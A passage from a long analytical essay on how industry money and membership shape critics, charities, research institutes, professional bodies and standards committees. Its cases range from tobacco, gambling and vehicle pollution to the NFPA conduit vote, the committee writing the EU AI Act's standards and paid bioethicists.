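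The WHO announced within weeks that it would not work with the foundation, and advised governments and public health bodies to do the same. The deans of 17 American and Canadian schools of public health said they would not take its money. The foundation could still pay for research, but many of the people it most needed to persuade refused to deal with it.

The foundation, which Philip Morris funded, promoted alternatives to cigarettes for smokers who would not quit, and the company was selling such alternatives. Even if Philip Morris never interfered with a study, its money expanded a line of research that suited its business plan, much as the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's grants had done. This is a concern even if, as the foundation's supporters could object, shunning it might leave smokers without useful findings.

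In 2023 Philip Morris International made a final payment of $122.5 million to the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, ending their funding agreement. The foundation later changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking. A critic that takes industry money is better off with a lump sum than with yearly instalments, because the funder can't threaten to withdraw money it has already paid. But a lump sum doesn't change who paid to start the organisation or their reason for doing so.

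### British gambling charities and the levy

Until 2025, British gambling companies had to contribute each year to research, education or treatment, but they could choose among recipients. The amounts were voluntary, according to the Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator. Much of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that commissioned research and treatment. Critics argued for years that this gave the industry influence over the work. GambleAware consistently denied this, according to SBC News (2025).

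A levy replaced these gifts in April 2025. According to the government's guidance, *Statutory gambling levy*, online operators pay 1.1% of their gross gambling yield, which is roughly what their customers lose. Casinos and betting shops pay 0.5%, and smaller businesses such as bingo halls pay 0.1% or 0.2%. A government speaker told the House of Lords that a company that refuses to pay risks losing its licence (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

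The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year. Half goes to treatment (mainly through the National Health Service in England), 30% to prevention and 20% to research. Public bodies choose the recipients, so a company can no longer punish a charity by donating to a friendlier one instead.

The Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID), part of the health department, runs the gambling harm prevention grants in England. OHID's *VCSE sector gambling harms prevention and resilience funding* (2026) required applicants to declare their interests and promise to take no direct industry money after 1 April 2026, apart from lottery money. Applicants also had to review any materials and methods they had adopted while the industry or GambleAware was funding them. This review is sensible because a leaflet written with industry money can stay in use long after the money stops.

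The change was hard on some charities. GambleAware had long supported a levy but, as SBC News (2026) reported, had expected to remain the distributor of the money. Instead, it closed in March 2026. OHID published its first list of grants on 7 April, a week after the old funding ended. The culture department had noticed the risk of a gap and, according to Civil Society's *Short-term fund 'rapidly' set up after gambling levy raises £120m* (2026), offered three months of stopgap money to charities that had lost their old funding and had not won a levy grant.

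Gamban, which makes software that blocks gambling websites, said OHID had refused it money because it was a limited company. It began charging users in England and Scotland. On 6 November OHID added it to the list after all, along with Gambling with Lives, a charity founded by bereaved families that campaigns against the industry's practices (Tupikova, 2026, *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*). A small charity without savings might not have lasted seven months. GamCare, which runs the national helpline and had relied mainly on GambleAware, was better prepared because its reserves had risen to £16 million, according to *GamCare Reserves Hit £16m Ahead Of Levy Shift* (2026).

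Evans (2026) reports in *OHID expands gambling-harm funding to £39.7 million across 40 organisations* that by November 2026 the prevention fund had grown from £25.4 million for 33 organisations to £39.7 million for 40. The allocations are provisional and run to 2028. Nobody can yet tell whether the charities have become more critical of the industry, but comparing their statements from before and after April 2026 would be a good test.

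The levy has given officials the power to withdraw funding, which companies used to hold. Vixio's *GambleAware’s Demise Stokes Fears Over Future Of UK Research, Treatment* (2025) reported a worry that this could politicise research. A charity that gets most of its income from OHID has a strong reason not to embarrass the health department, even if it can now criticise bookmakers freely. The levy's income also depends on how much gamblers lose. If losses fell by a quarter across all types of gambling, the fund would lose about £30 million a year, so everyone it supports has a small financial interest in the industry doing well.

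### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American research body founded in 1980, takes money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which limits pollution from vehicles, and the vehicle makers that have to comply. The two sides often disagree, and HEI funds and reviews research on air pollution for both.

HEI's best-known test began with the Six Cities study, in which Harvard researchers followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. They found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one, and linked the difference to fine particles, or soot. In 1997 the EPA relied on this study and a larger one by the American Cancer Society to set its first limits on fine particles. The Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* (2012) recounts how carmakers and other industries fought the rules and their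 allies demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised participants confidentiality. As a compromise, it gave the data to HEI.

The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes how the audit worked. At the time, the EPA typically supplied half of HEI's income, and 28 makers and sellers of vehicles and engines supplied the other half. HEI's board appointed an expert panel, which held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. An advisory board of scientists and interested parties helped decide which questions the team should test. A separate panel then reviewed the results. Interested parties could thus raise objections before anyone knew the results, but had no say in what the results were.

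Krewski's team checked a sample of the original records and repeated the calculations. It found a 28% increase in deaths where Harvard had found 26%, and 18% where the Cancer Society study had found 17%. It then tested other explanations for the differences between cities, such as income, hospital beds and water hardness, and most of them changed the results little. But allowing for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, weakened the link between fine particles and deaths, which the team also reported.

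The main finding went against the carmakers' interest, which is good evidence that they did not control the work. It is weaker evidence of independence from the EPA, which had already based a rule on the two studies and wanted them confirmed. When two funders want opposite answers, any clear answer will please one of them. The sulphur dioxide result is more reassuring about the EPA's influence because it complicated the agency's case. The reaction of John Graham, a Harvard risk analyst who had criticised the EPA, is also reassuring. He approved of giving the data to HEI, though he still thought the public should have them.

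HEI's sponsors influence its choice of subjects. According to the description of its latest EPA grant on HigherGov, a site that tracks US government awards, HEI funds research on needs that its public and private sponsors have identified in a five-year plan. Expert committees then pick the studies and review the reports. This protects the findings from sponsors' influence better than it protects the choice of questions, because a subject that both the EPA and the carmakers preferred to avoid might never enter the plan.

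The balance between the two payers has become less secure. According to its accounts, the Health Effects Institute (HEI) received 56% of its $13.3 million income from the EPA and 40% from industry in the year to June 2025. But the EPA's grants for the main air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in a year, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. Separate EPA contracts for energy research, which more than doubled to $5.1 million, kept the two payers' totals close to balance. In September 2025 the EPA awarded HEI $15 million over five years for its environment and health work. That is $3 million a year, more than in 2025 but less than in 2024.

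The public funder's budget may also shrink. In 2025 the administration proposed cutting the EPA's budget by 54%, to $4.16 billion (EPA, 2025). A Senate committee instead proposed $8.66 billion, a cut of $479 million, according to the American Thoracic Society. If the EPA stopped funding HEI, carmakers would be almost its only funders, and HEI would lose the joint funding that made its audit credible.

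HEI's funding is very concentrated by the measure used for the $10 million NGO. Counting the EPA as one funder and all the companies as another gives a score of about 0.47, equivalent to roughly two equal donors. HEI accepts this risk in return for funders who watch each other, so it needs a large reserve. Its net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million in two years, and only $2.1 million of the remaining amount is free of donor restrictions. Closing the gap left by the EPA over 18 months would take about $5.5 million by the earlier formula. The true figure is probably lower because HEI could stop commissioning studies, though commissioning them is its purpose.

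### Refusing all industry money

People who defend industry funding argue that critics without it can't afford to hire engineers or run long studies, and that they make technical mistakes which companies then use to dismiss them. The cases give this argument some support. Brune credits Beyond Coal and its allies with preventing more than 160 new coal plants, and gas industry money paid for part of that campaign. GambleAware's programmes, by its own account, helped tens of thousands of people a year. HEI's audit took three years and involved a warehouse full of data, and it might have convinced fewer sceptics if the carmakers had not helped to pay for it.

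An NGO can often get information about an industry without taking its money. It can buy the industry's products, hire people who have left it, and put questions to companies that have never funded the NGO. Members of the Sierra Club's chapters learned about fracking from wells near their homes. By one chapter's account, the national board knew much less about fracking while the Club was taking money from the gas industry. A company that wants well-informed critics can also publish its data or open its facilities to all of them. If it shares information only with the critics it funds, it is getting something in return for its money.

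An NGO that refuses company gifts may struggle to replace the money. A levy on the industry can raise far more than most NGOs could collect from members, but only a legislature can impose one, and Britain took twenty years to do so after passing the Gambling Act of 2005. Matched funding needs a public agency willing to pay its half. A founder who refuses company gifts and has neither of these sources will probably run a smaller organisation for some years.

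How much industry funding matters depends on the NGO's work. A helpline can take pooled industry money and still help its callers, provided the companies don't decide what its staff may advise. An NGO whose main product is its judgement of those companies loses more by taking their money, because people who distrust the funding have little reason to read its reports. It should refuse the companies' gifts and budget for the expertise that might have come with them. For the $10 million NGO, three experienced engineers at $200,000 each would cost 6% of its income, slightly more than one of its twenty donors gives.

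## Professional and standards bodies: who joins, votes and sponsors

A membership body can refuse an industry's gifts and still depend on the industry for many of its members' jobs. A dietitians' association admits dietitians who work for food companies. A committee that writes a standard for electrical cable needs people who understand cable, and most of them work for firms that make or install it. They usually serve as volunteers, so their employers pay for their time and travel. A company may also lend the room and pay for lunch. Little of this support appears in the body's accounts, so a list of payments would miss most of it.

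Relying on volunteers favours people whose employers gain from the outcome. Suppose 40 of a committee's 100 members work in the industry. If they attend 90% of meetings and the other members attend 30%, an average meeting has 36 people from the industry and 18 from elsewhere. Industry members then make up two thirds of those present without anyone breaking a rule.

Members of a profession may also value what companies offer them personally. According to *Interactions Between Nutrition Professionals and Industry*, dietitians and nutritionists can get extra income and free or cheap training from food companies, which gain a better image and more brand loyalty in return.

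### Doctors, dietitians and paediatricians

In February 1964, a month after the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, the research foundation of the American Medical Association (AMA) accepted $10 million from six cigarette makers. The companies eventually gave about $18 million. A committee appointed by the AMA awarded the grants. Ten years earlier, researchers had urged the companies to fund an established scientific body instead of founding their own, and this programme seemed to do that.

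In the same month, however, the AMA wrote to the Federal Trade Commission to oppose health warnings on cigarettes, arguing that smokers already knew the dangers. The AMA was also fighting the plan that became Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, and wanted the votes of congressmen from tobacco states, so the money may not explain the letter. An industry can help a professional body with its political aims as well as with money. The research programme ended in the 1970s. The AMA later turned against the industry, calling for a ban on tobacco advertising in 1985 and urging investors to sell tobacco shares in 1996.

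By 1997 the American Medical Association (AMA) was looking for new income. That August it agreed to let the appliance maker Sunbeam put the AMA's name on home health products such as thermometers, blood-pressure monitors and heating pads. The five-year deal was exclusive and would pay the AMA a royalty on sales, but the AMA had no plans to test the products. Doctors and consumer groups protested, and the AMA backed out within weeks. The contract had no break clause, and Sunbeam sued for breach. In 1998 the AMA paid $9.9 million to settle. Several senior executives lost their jobs, and the association adopted written principles for its dealings with companies.

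The US Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics, which has about 100,000 members, certifies dietitians and comments on the national dietary guidelines. *The corporate capture of the nutrition profession in the USA* (Carriedo, Pinsky and colleagues, 2022) examines the Academy's ties to food, drug and farming companies, using more than 80,000 pages of emails and attachments. US Right to Know, a campaign group, obtained these through a state open-records request to a Georgia school district for the correspondence of Donna Martin, who served as the Academy's treasurer and later its president.

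Companies gave the Academy's charitable foundation $15 million between 2009 and 2015. The foundation passed more than $6 million of this to members through scholarships, awards, research grants and similar programmes. A young dietitian could therefore receive a grant funded by a food company without ever dealing with one. The Academy also held shares in PepsiCo and Nestlé. Martin wrote in 2014 that she had no problem with the PepsiCo holding but wondered whether "someone will say something about that".

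Members did object the next year, when the Academy announced a partnership with the food company Kraft that looked to many like an endorsement of Kraft's processed cheese slices. The board had gone ahead even though the Academy's managers predicted that the deal might alienate members, but it dropped the deal after they protested. The Academy was negotiating with the seed and pesticide company Monsanto at the time, and a director of the foundation wrote to the board, "please, let's not announce Monsanto any time soon".

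The best evidence that sponsorship affected the Academy's work concerns a task force on genetically modified food. In 2017 its report seemed likely to criticise products of sponsors, including Monsanto, and directors tried to delay it until after a board meeting that was due to discuss company funding. Carriedo and colleagues also suggest, on weaker evidence, that the Academy amended its position paper on vegetarian diets in ways that suited its sponsors. They cite a complaint from the National Dairy Council, which helped to fund the Academy. But the Council complained in April 2017, four months after the revised paper came out, so the complaint can't explain the revision. The Academy's chief executive also wrote that she resented the Council's mention of its sponsorship.

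The emails come largely from one leader's account, the researchers interviewed nobody, and one of them worked for US Right to Know. The Academy published a point-by-point rebuttal. *Concerns about the ‘corporate capture’ of The Academy article* (Butler, Downs and colleagues, 2023) called the study a source of misinformation. *Authors’ response to the letter* (Carriedo, Pinsky and colleagues, 2023) answered that the researchers had used standard methods on documents anyone can read. The dispute is mostly about how to interpret the Academy's conduct, and the emails about Kraft and Monsanto are hard to explain away.

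The Academy tightened its rules. Sponsors' products must now broadly fit the Academy's official positions, and its logo may not appear on any product. Coca-Cola and Nestlé disappeared from the list of sponsors, but Abbott, which sells infant formula, and other companies replaced them. Carriedo and colleagues also found that directors still did not have to disclose their conflicts of interest to the public.

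Britain's Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health used to accept money from makers of formula milk, whose products compete with the breastfeeding that paediatricians recommend. In 2016, members at its annual meeting voted to stop. The college's leaders then consulted the wider membership and decided to keep taking the money under stricter conditions. In February 2019, after criticism of formula companies' sponsorship of a conference in Cairo, the college gave up such funding altogether.

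Members were the main check on the leaders in the Sunbeam, Kraft and formula-milk cases. They could act because they learned of the deals, but the AMA and the Academy told them only after the deals were done. A professional body that wants this protection should publish a proposed sponsorship before signing it and let members vote it down. This won't work in a profession where the sponsors employ most members.

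### The vote on plastic conduit

Members of a standards body often have a direct financial interest in the standards it sets. The US Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) concerned members of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) who organised to influence its electrical code. The NFPA is a private body with more than 31,500 members, and its code is the most influential of its kind in the United States. Many state and local governments adopt it as law with little or no change, and insurers and inspectors rely on it.

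The code allowed builders to run electrical wires through steel tubing, or conduit. In 1980 Indian Head began to sell plastic conduit, which bends more easily, and proposed that the code allow it. One of the NFPA's expert panels agreed. The proposal then went to the annual meeting, where it needed a simple majority of the members present.

Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, met other steel companies and its sales agents to plan a response. Together they recruited 230 people to join the NFPA, attend the meeting and vote no. Allied recruited 155 of them, including employees of divisions that sold nothing electrical and the wife of a sales director. The steel interests paid more than $100,000 for memberships, registration and travel. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and how to vote. None of the recruits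 spoke against the proposal, and few had the technical papers needed to follow the discussion.

The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Only about one member in forty had voted, so 230 newcomers were enough to defeat it. Indian Head appealed to the NFPA's board, which let the result stand because the steel companies had got round the rules without breaking them.

Indian Head then sued under antitrust law. The jury agreed that Allied had broken no NFPA rule and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. It still held Allied liable for subverting the process and unreasonably restraining trade, and awarded $3.8 million, which the law triples. The trial judge threw out the verdict, relying on an earlier ruling, *Noerr*, that companies may join forces to lobby the government even if they want to hurt a competitor. Since legislatures routinely copied the code, he thought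 lobbying the NFPA was much the same as lobbying them.

An appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court upheld its decision, seven to two. Justice Brennan reasoned that the NFPA was a private association whose voters included people with money at stake, and that no government had given it official authority. Allied was free to argue its case to the NFPA or lobby legislatures, but it could not claim immunity after filling the meeting with voters who shared its financial interest. Brennan added that an association's weak rules don't make such conduct lawful. Justice White, dissenting, thought the NFPA's work was so close to lawmaking that the immunity should apply, and complained that the majority had given lower courts no usable test.

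The ruling gives a rival company a reason to sue, because the company can recover lost profits. A consumer group that loses a packed vote on safety has no lost profits to claim, so it needs better voting rules to prevent packing.

### Cigarette tests and document formats

An industry can dominate a standards committee if nobody else attends. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards bodies, which send delegates to its technical committees. Bialous and Yach (2001), in *Whose Standard Is It, Anyway?*, used tobacco companies' internal documents to trace the origins of ISO's cigarette standards. (Yach later headed the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World.) They found that the industry, working through a research association named CORESTA, had supplied much of the science, and many of the proposed standards, that ISO then adopted, including the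 machine test for tar and nicotine.

The details of that test matter because many filters have tiny holes that let in air and dilute the smoke. Smokers often cover the holes with their fingers or lips, and draw harder when the smoke is thin. *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco* gives the settings for the ISO test and a stricter Canadian one. In the ISO test, a machine takes one 35-millilitre puff a minute with the holes open. In the Canadian test, it takes two 55-millilitre puffs a minute with the holes blocked, about three times the volume. A cigarette can therefore have a low ISO tar reading and still give a smoker plenty of tar. The European Union caps tar at 10 milligrams per cigarette, measured by the ISO method, so a technical choice that few people outside the industry had followed became part of public health law.

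Microsoft's campaign for its document format, Office Open XML, was more like the conduit vote. In 2007 the company wanted ISO to approve the format, partly because governments prefer software that uses recognised standards. Each national standards body had to take a position. Shortly before the Swedish committee voted in August, more than twenty companies joined it, most of them Microsoft's business partners. The committee then approved the format by a large majority.

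A Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support if they joined and voted in favour. Microsoft said this was against its policy and it had withdrawn the offer. The Swedish standards institute annulled the vote, but only because one company had voted more than once. The companies that joined late had paid their fees and broken no rule. There was no time to vote again, so Sweden abstained. The format narrowly failed in the international ballot that September and passed in 2008 after revisions.

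### Rules on who may vote

Many standards bodies sort their members into interest categories, such as makers, users, inspectors and consumers, and limit the share of seats that any one category may hold. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards bodies, sets the limit at one third for committees on safety standards and one half for others. Some bodies also make new members wait before voting, and the NFPA now requires 180 days of membership to vote at its technical meeting. A standards body or a government can also fund seats for people who represent the public.

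The conduit vote is a good test of these rules because the numbers are known. If all 230 recruits voted no, and everyone else would have voted the same way under any rule, the other members favoured plastic by 390 to 164.

| Rule | For plastic | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules of 1980 | 390 | 394 | Rejected |
| Recruits have joined too recently to vote | 390 | 164 | Approved |
| Allied's 155 recruits share one vote | 390 | 240 | Approved |
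| The recruits may cast at most a third of all votes | 390 | 394 | Rejected |
| The recruits may cast at most a quarter of all votes | 390 | 348 | Approved |
| Approval needs two thirds of the votes | 390 | 394 | Rejected |
| Five more public-interest members attend and favour plastic | 395 | 394 | Approved |

The usual cap of one third would have failed, because the recruits cast only 29% of the votes. It could have worked if the NFPA had also counted long-standing members who worked for steel companies, but their number isn't known. Even a lower cap depends on putting people in the right category, and the sales director's wife could have registered as a consumer. A body therefore needs to ask who employs each member and who paid for their trip, and to treat everyone funded by the same source as one group.

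A waiting period would have changed the result most, but only because the steel companies enrolled their voters late. The NFPA revises its code every three years, so a company that planned ahead could enrol voters early for a few hundred dollars each. A waiting period would also have stopped the late joiners in Sweden, who were separate firms and so would have been unaffected by a limit of one vote per company.

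Requiring a larger majority helps whoever wants to block a change, even though it sounds safer. If the NFPA had required two thirds, steel companies would have needed only 32 recruits to keep plastic out. In any body that judges an industry, a company that likes the present rules only has to prevent agreement.

Paid public-interest members could have tipped such a close vote, but we can't assume they would have favoured plastic. The fear that burning plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes in tall buildings had a scientific basis. The NFPA approved plastic for buildings of fewer than three storeys in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987. Paid members would have been more useful for asking the steel group to explain its objections, since none of its recruits had explained them. They would also have helped on the cigarette standards, where a cap on the industry's share would have left many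 seats empty.

The NFPA's expert panel approved plastic, but the larger meeting overruled it. A balanced panel gives little protection if anyone can join the meeting that makes the final decision. A founder should therefore apply the voting rules to whichever group decides last.

### Who writes the standards for the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies with "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education, at work or in the courts, to manage risks and use suitable data, among other duties. The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards, which the European Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write. If the Commission accepts a standard and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the matching parts of the Act.

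A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Some of the questions it faces are about values as much as engineering, such as how much bias a hiring system may have. *Standardised bias?* describes a dilemma that some commentators see here: the standards bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to settle such questions themselves, but if they wait for people with opposed interests to agree, the questions may never be settled.

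*Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined who sits on the committee. CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of members, so the researchers searched LinkedIn and other websites. Of the 143 people they found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, which together made up 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

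The list was incomplete, as the Commission said there were more than 200 experts. If there were exactly 200, the share from companies and consultancies could have been from 39% to 68%, depending on who the missing people were. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some experts were more likely than others to mention the committee online, but consultants advertise their expertise to get work and may mention it more often than civil servants do.

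The European Commission replied to a complaint about the process in February 2026. It said that, according to a 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. A year earlier it had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still had the majority. The two counts may differ mainly in how they treat consultants. If the 24 consultants on the campaigners' list counted as independents, the industry's share would fall from 55% to 38%. Outsiders cannot check this because the questionnaire's results are on an internal platform. Consultants on the committee do not have to declare publicly who is paying them, so even a complete list of names would not show how many work for industry.

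Headcounts also don't show how the committee decides. Experts in the working groups represent themselves and their employers, but national standards bodies vote on the drafts, after forming a position in their own committees. A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced much the same opinion in a meeting, and that "they all have the same line manager". Two of the 89 members of Britain's national committee came from civil society. An officer on another national committee said that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards.

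Microsoft co-hosted a plenary in its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation's leader has to present the position agreed in their country, which limits their power, but an experienced delegate can still have considerable influence by choosing when to object and how firmly.

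EU law gives small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups the right to take part in setting standards through four organisations that the EU helps to fund. The grants total about €4.2 million a year on average and cover work on every kind of standard, not just AI. The four organisations can't vote on the drafts, but the small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management, and the trade unions' representative leads a group on inclusiveness. These roles give them more influence on the text than their lack of votes would suggest.

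In a reply attached to the Commission's, CEN and CENELEC pointed out that every draft goes through a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment, before the national bodies' final vote. They also said they had done more than usual to inform the public, with a dedicated website and a newsletter. But their rules keep working documents inside the organisations. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to speed up the late AI standards. One lets a draft that does well at enquiry skip the final vote, which gives opponents one fewer chance to stop it.

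The Commission's own review is a stronger safeguard. Many companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited, for the Act's rules on quality management. The standard deals with risks to the organisation, whereas the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. The Commission ruled it unsuitable. In February 2025 its staff also reviewed all the drafts and found several problems. Such a review can catch a standard that contradicts the law, but it is less likely to catch one that fits the law and requires little of companies.

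Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, including disclosure of members' affiliations and a ban on conflicts of interest. The Commission refused, partly because a ban would exclude the companies that build AI systems and know most about them. That is a fair objection to the ban, but not to disclosure, which would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

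The complaint went to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates EU institutions. According to her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the EU's highest court has ruled that the public must have access to finished standards that form part of EU law, but has not decided whether the same applies to minutes and lists of participants. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly and is working to involve civil society, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

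The rules may soon change, because the Commission has proposed a regulation on standards with new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, but the EU's legislature still has to approve it. For now, the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Until it also shows employers and consultants' clients, nobody can tell how many people in a meeting work for the same company, and a cap on any company's share would be impossible to enforce.

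## Academic ethicists paid or seated by companies

A company that wants an ethicist's support may need only one, whereas the steel companies had to recruit 230 people to win the vote on plastic conduit. Because ethicists disagree about most hard questions, the company can usually find one who already shares its view. In other ways, professors of ethics seem well placed to criticise an industry. A university pays their salaries and many have tenure, so a company can't easily get them dismissed. Companies reach them by giving money to their institutes, hiring them as consultants or offering them seats on advisory boards.

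| Arrangement | Who sets the question | Who can end it | Whether outsiders see the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift to an institute | The institute, within the purpose of the gift | The company, when the next payment is due | Usually, because academics publish their work |
| Consultant's fee | The company | Either side, often after a single job | Seldom, because consultants usually sign secrecy agreements |
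| Seat on an advisory board | Mostly the company | The company can dissolve the board, and a member can resign | Only if the company allows it or a member speaks out |

An ethicist can have several ties to industry at once. In 2001 Arthur Caplan ran a bioethics centre at the University of Pennsylvania that took money from several drug and biotechnology companies. He also consulted for companies and had sat on the ethics board of one, Advanced Cell Technology. *And now, ethics for sale?* (Boyce, 2001) reported that he passed his consulting fees on to the centre. He therefore didn't profit personally from the fees, but the centre had another reason to keep his clients happy.

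### Two company boards on embryo research

Bioethicists, who study moral questions in medicine and biology, argued about such offers long before AI companies made them. In the late 1990s Geron, a California biotechnology company, funded research at three American universities to isolate human embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any tissue in the body. Many people thought it was wrong to take these cells from embryos. *Geron Corporation and the Role of Ethics Advice* (Eaton, Farquharson and Ozawa, 2004) reports that Geron's managers expected a public controversy and suggested an outside evaluation. Thomas Okarma, the vice president of research and development, set up an ethics advisory board in 1998.

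The board had five members, and Karen Lebacqz, who taught ethics at a seminary in Berkeley, chaired it. Her church's press release, the United Church of Christ's *UCC ethicist advises on guidelines for human cell cultivation* (1998), summarises the board's six-point code:

- Researchers should treat the cells with the respect due to human tissue.
- Couples who provide embryos must give full consent and understand the commercial prospects.
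- The research must not involve cloning.
- It must follow accepted norms for research on people and animals.
- Its benefits must reach poor countries as well as rich ones.
- Both an independent board and an institutional review board, the committee that checks research on human subjects, should approve it.

The point about poor countries could have cost Geron a lot of money, so the code wasn't written simply to please the company. But Geron did not have to follow the code. By the time it appeared, two university teams had already grown the cells, so the board could no longer advise on whether to try growing them.

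In March 1999 the five members of Geron's ethics board published *Research with Human Embryonic Stem Cells* (Lebacqz, Mendiola and colleagues, 1999) in a bioethics journal. They all agreed that scientists could do such research ethically under certain conditions. If ethicists had been evenly split and Geron had picked five at random, all five would have approved only about 3% of the time. The agreement may reflect who was willing to join, and whom Geron asked, as much as the strength of the argument. A company can hardly seat someone who thinks its main project is murder. A board of people who accept the research can still advise on how to do it ethically, but its approval is poor evidence that the research is acceptable.

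Geron later acquired the means to clone tissues and animals, which raised harder questions than the stem cells had. Okarma, the executive in charge of the research, then reviewed whether to change the board's mandate, structure and scope, and so was deciding what the critics could examine.

Advanced Cell Technology, a Massachusetts company that worked on cloning, had an ethics board of 11 members. In *Absent federal oversight, stem cell companies police themselves* (Elias, 2001), the company's chief executive, Michael West, explained that shareholders would think him irresponsible if he gave the board a veto. Ronald Green, the Dartmouth professor who chaired the board, said his power was to protest publicly if the company broke the board's guidelines. But he would not give the reporter a copy of them, so outsiders could not have recognised a breach unless Green told them about it. One rule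 he did describe required the company to destroy embryos before they were 15 days old, but the company gave up little by following it, because stem cells lose much of their value to scientists after two weeks.

Glenn McGee, a colleague of Caplan's, left the board in October 2000 after learning that the company was cloning endangered animals. In his resignation letter, he complained that the company had made no systematic effort to keep the board informed. He made the letter public the following July and said he was "clearly being used". Green replied that the company had convened the board to consider taking stem cells from cloned human embryos, and that animals were never part of the board's job. Both accounts may be accurate, in which case the company kept the board away from a controversial project by asking it about a different one.

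Caplan resigned too. According to Christianity Today, he said the company was using his name without seeking his advice. The remaining members answered their critics in a 2002 article (abstract on PhilArchive), writing that the company's scientists and managers "have paid attention". That may well be true, but the company kept its discussions with the board private, so nobody outside could compare the advice with what the company did.

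Even this board was more open than some. When the Jones Institute for Reproductive Medicine announced that it had created embryos for research, it cited the approval of three ethics panels but refused to name any of their members.

### The argument over fees

Carl Elliott, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota, set out the best-known case against this work. In *Pharma Buys a Conscience*, Elliott (2001) rejected a comparison between ethics consultants and accountants made by Thomas Donaldson, who directed the ethics programme at the Wharton business school. Donaldson's argument was that companies pay accountants to audit them, and accountants stay honest because they need a reputation for integrity. Elliott answered that another accountant can check the books and find out whether an auditor ignored a fraud, but nobody can check an ethicist's verdict this way. Ethicists start from different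 religions and theories, and they may change their minds for good reasons, so an outsider can't tell an honest change of mind from a paid one.

Elliott also argued that taking company money is wrong even when it doesn't affect the ethicist's judgment. A policeman who takes a bribe to overlook a speeding offence has still taken a bribe if he writes the ticket anyway. People trust judges because nobody with a stake in the case pays them, and Elliott thought the public trusted ethicists for much the same reason. In the terms used for outside critics generally, he was defending independence in appearance as valuable in itself. He also wrote that a consultant might appear to be keeping watch on a company that was using her for show.

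Rasmussen (2006), in *Bioethics Consultation for Pharmaceutical Corporations*, describes how a company could select an ethicist for her views without her knowledge. The company reads the journals, finds a scholar who has already defended the kind of research it plans, and asks for her opinion. She gives it honestly and has done nothing wrong. Rasmussen doubts that companies often buy opinions outright, since an ethicist's approval is probably not worth the scandal if the deal becomes public. She sees no easy remedy for selection, because forcing companies to hire their opponents would mostly produce arguments.

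Drug companies could also punish an institute by withdrawing donations. In 2000, the journal of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, ran a special issue on the antidepressant Prozac that included an article highly critical of the drug industry. Eli Lilly, which makes Prozac, then withdrew its annual gift of $25,000, the center's largest yearly corporate donation, and named the issue as its reason. Some bioethicists were encouraged because the editors had published without regard to Lilly's reaction. Elliott thought funders would win if editors faced such choices often enough. The editors' decision is good evidence that they were independent at the time, but later editors know that a critical issue can lose the center a donation.

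Defenders of paid work had better replies than the one about accountants. Laurie Zoloth, a member of Geron's board, pointed out in *Bioethicists turn critical spotlight on themselves* that universities and foundations pay ethicists too, and that tenured professors can easily afford to refuse a fee. Unpaid advisers still gain access to powerful people and secret knowledge, which helps their careers, and this is a strong objection to a ban on fees. Geron and Advanced Cell paid their board members only expenses and a small daily allowance, and Advanced Cell would have had much the same troubles if it had paid nothing.

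*Bioethics Consultation in the Private Sector* (Brody, Dubbler and colleagues, 2002) is the main reply. Ten bioethicists, including Caplan and Zoloth, wrote it as a task force convened by two professional societies, which did not endorse their conclusions. The report assumes that people should encourage companies to seek ethical advice. It argues that ethicists deserve payment like other experts and that rich companies are odd recipients of free work, then sets out risks to the consultant's independence and ways to manage them. Brian (2012) describes the report in some detail in *Assessing Corporate Bioethics*, a dissertation on company ethics committees.

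According to Brian, the report made suggestions and raised issues to consider, but never called any activity unacceptable. That year the Center for Science in the Public Interest, an American consumer group, wrote to bioethics organisations asking them to define which ties they would not accept.

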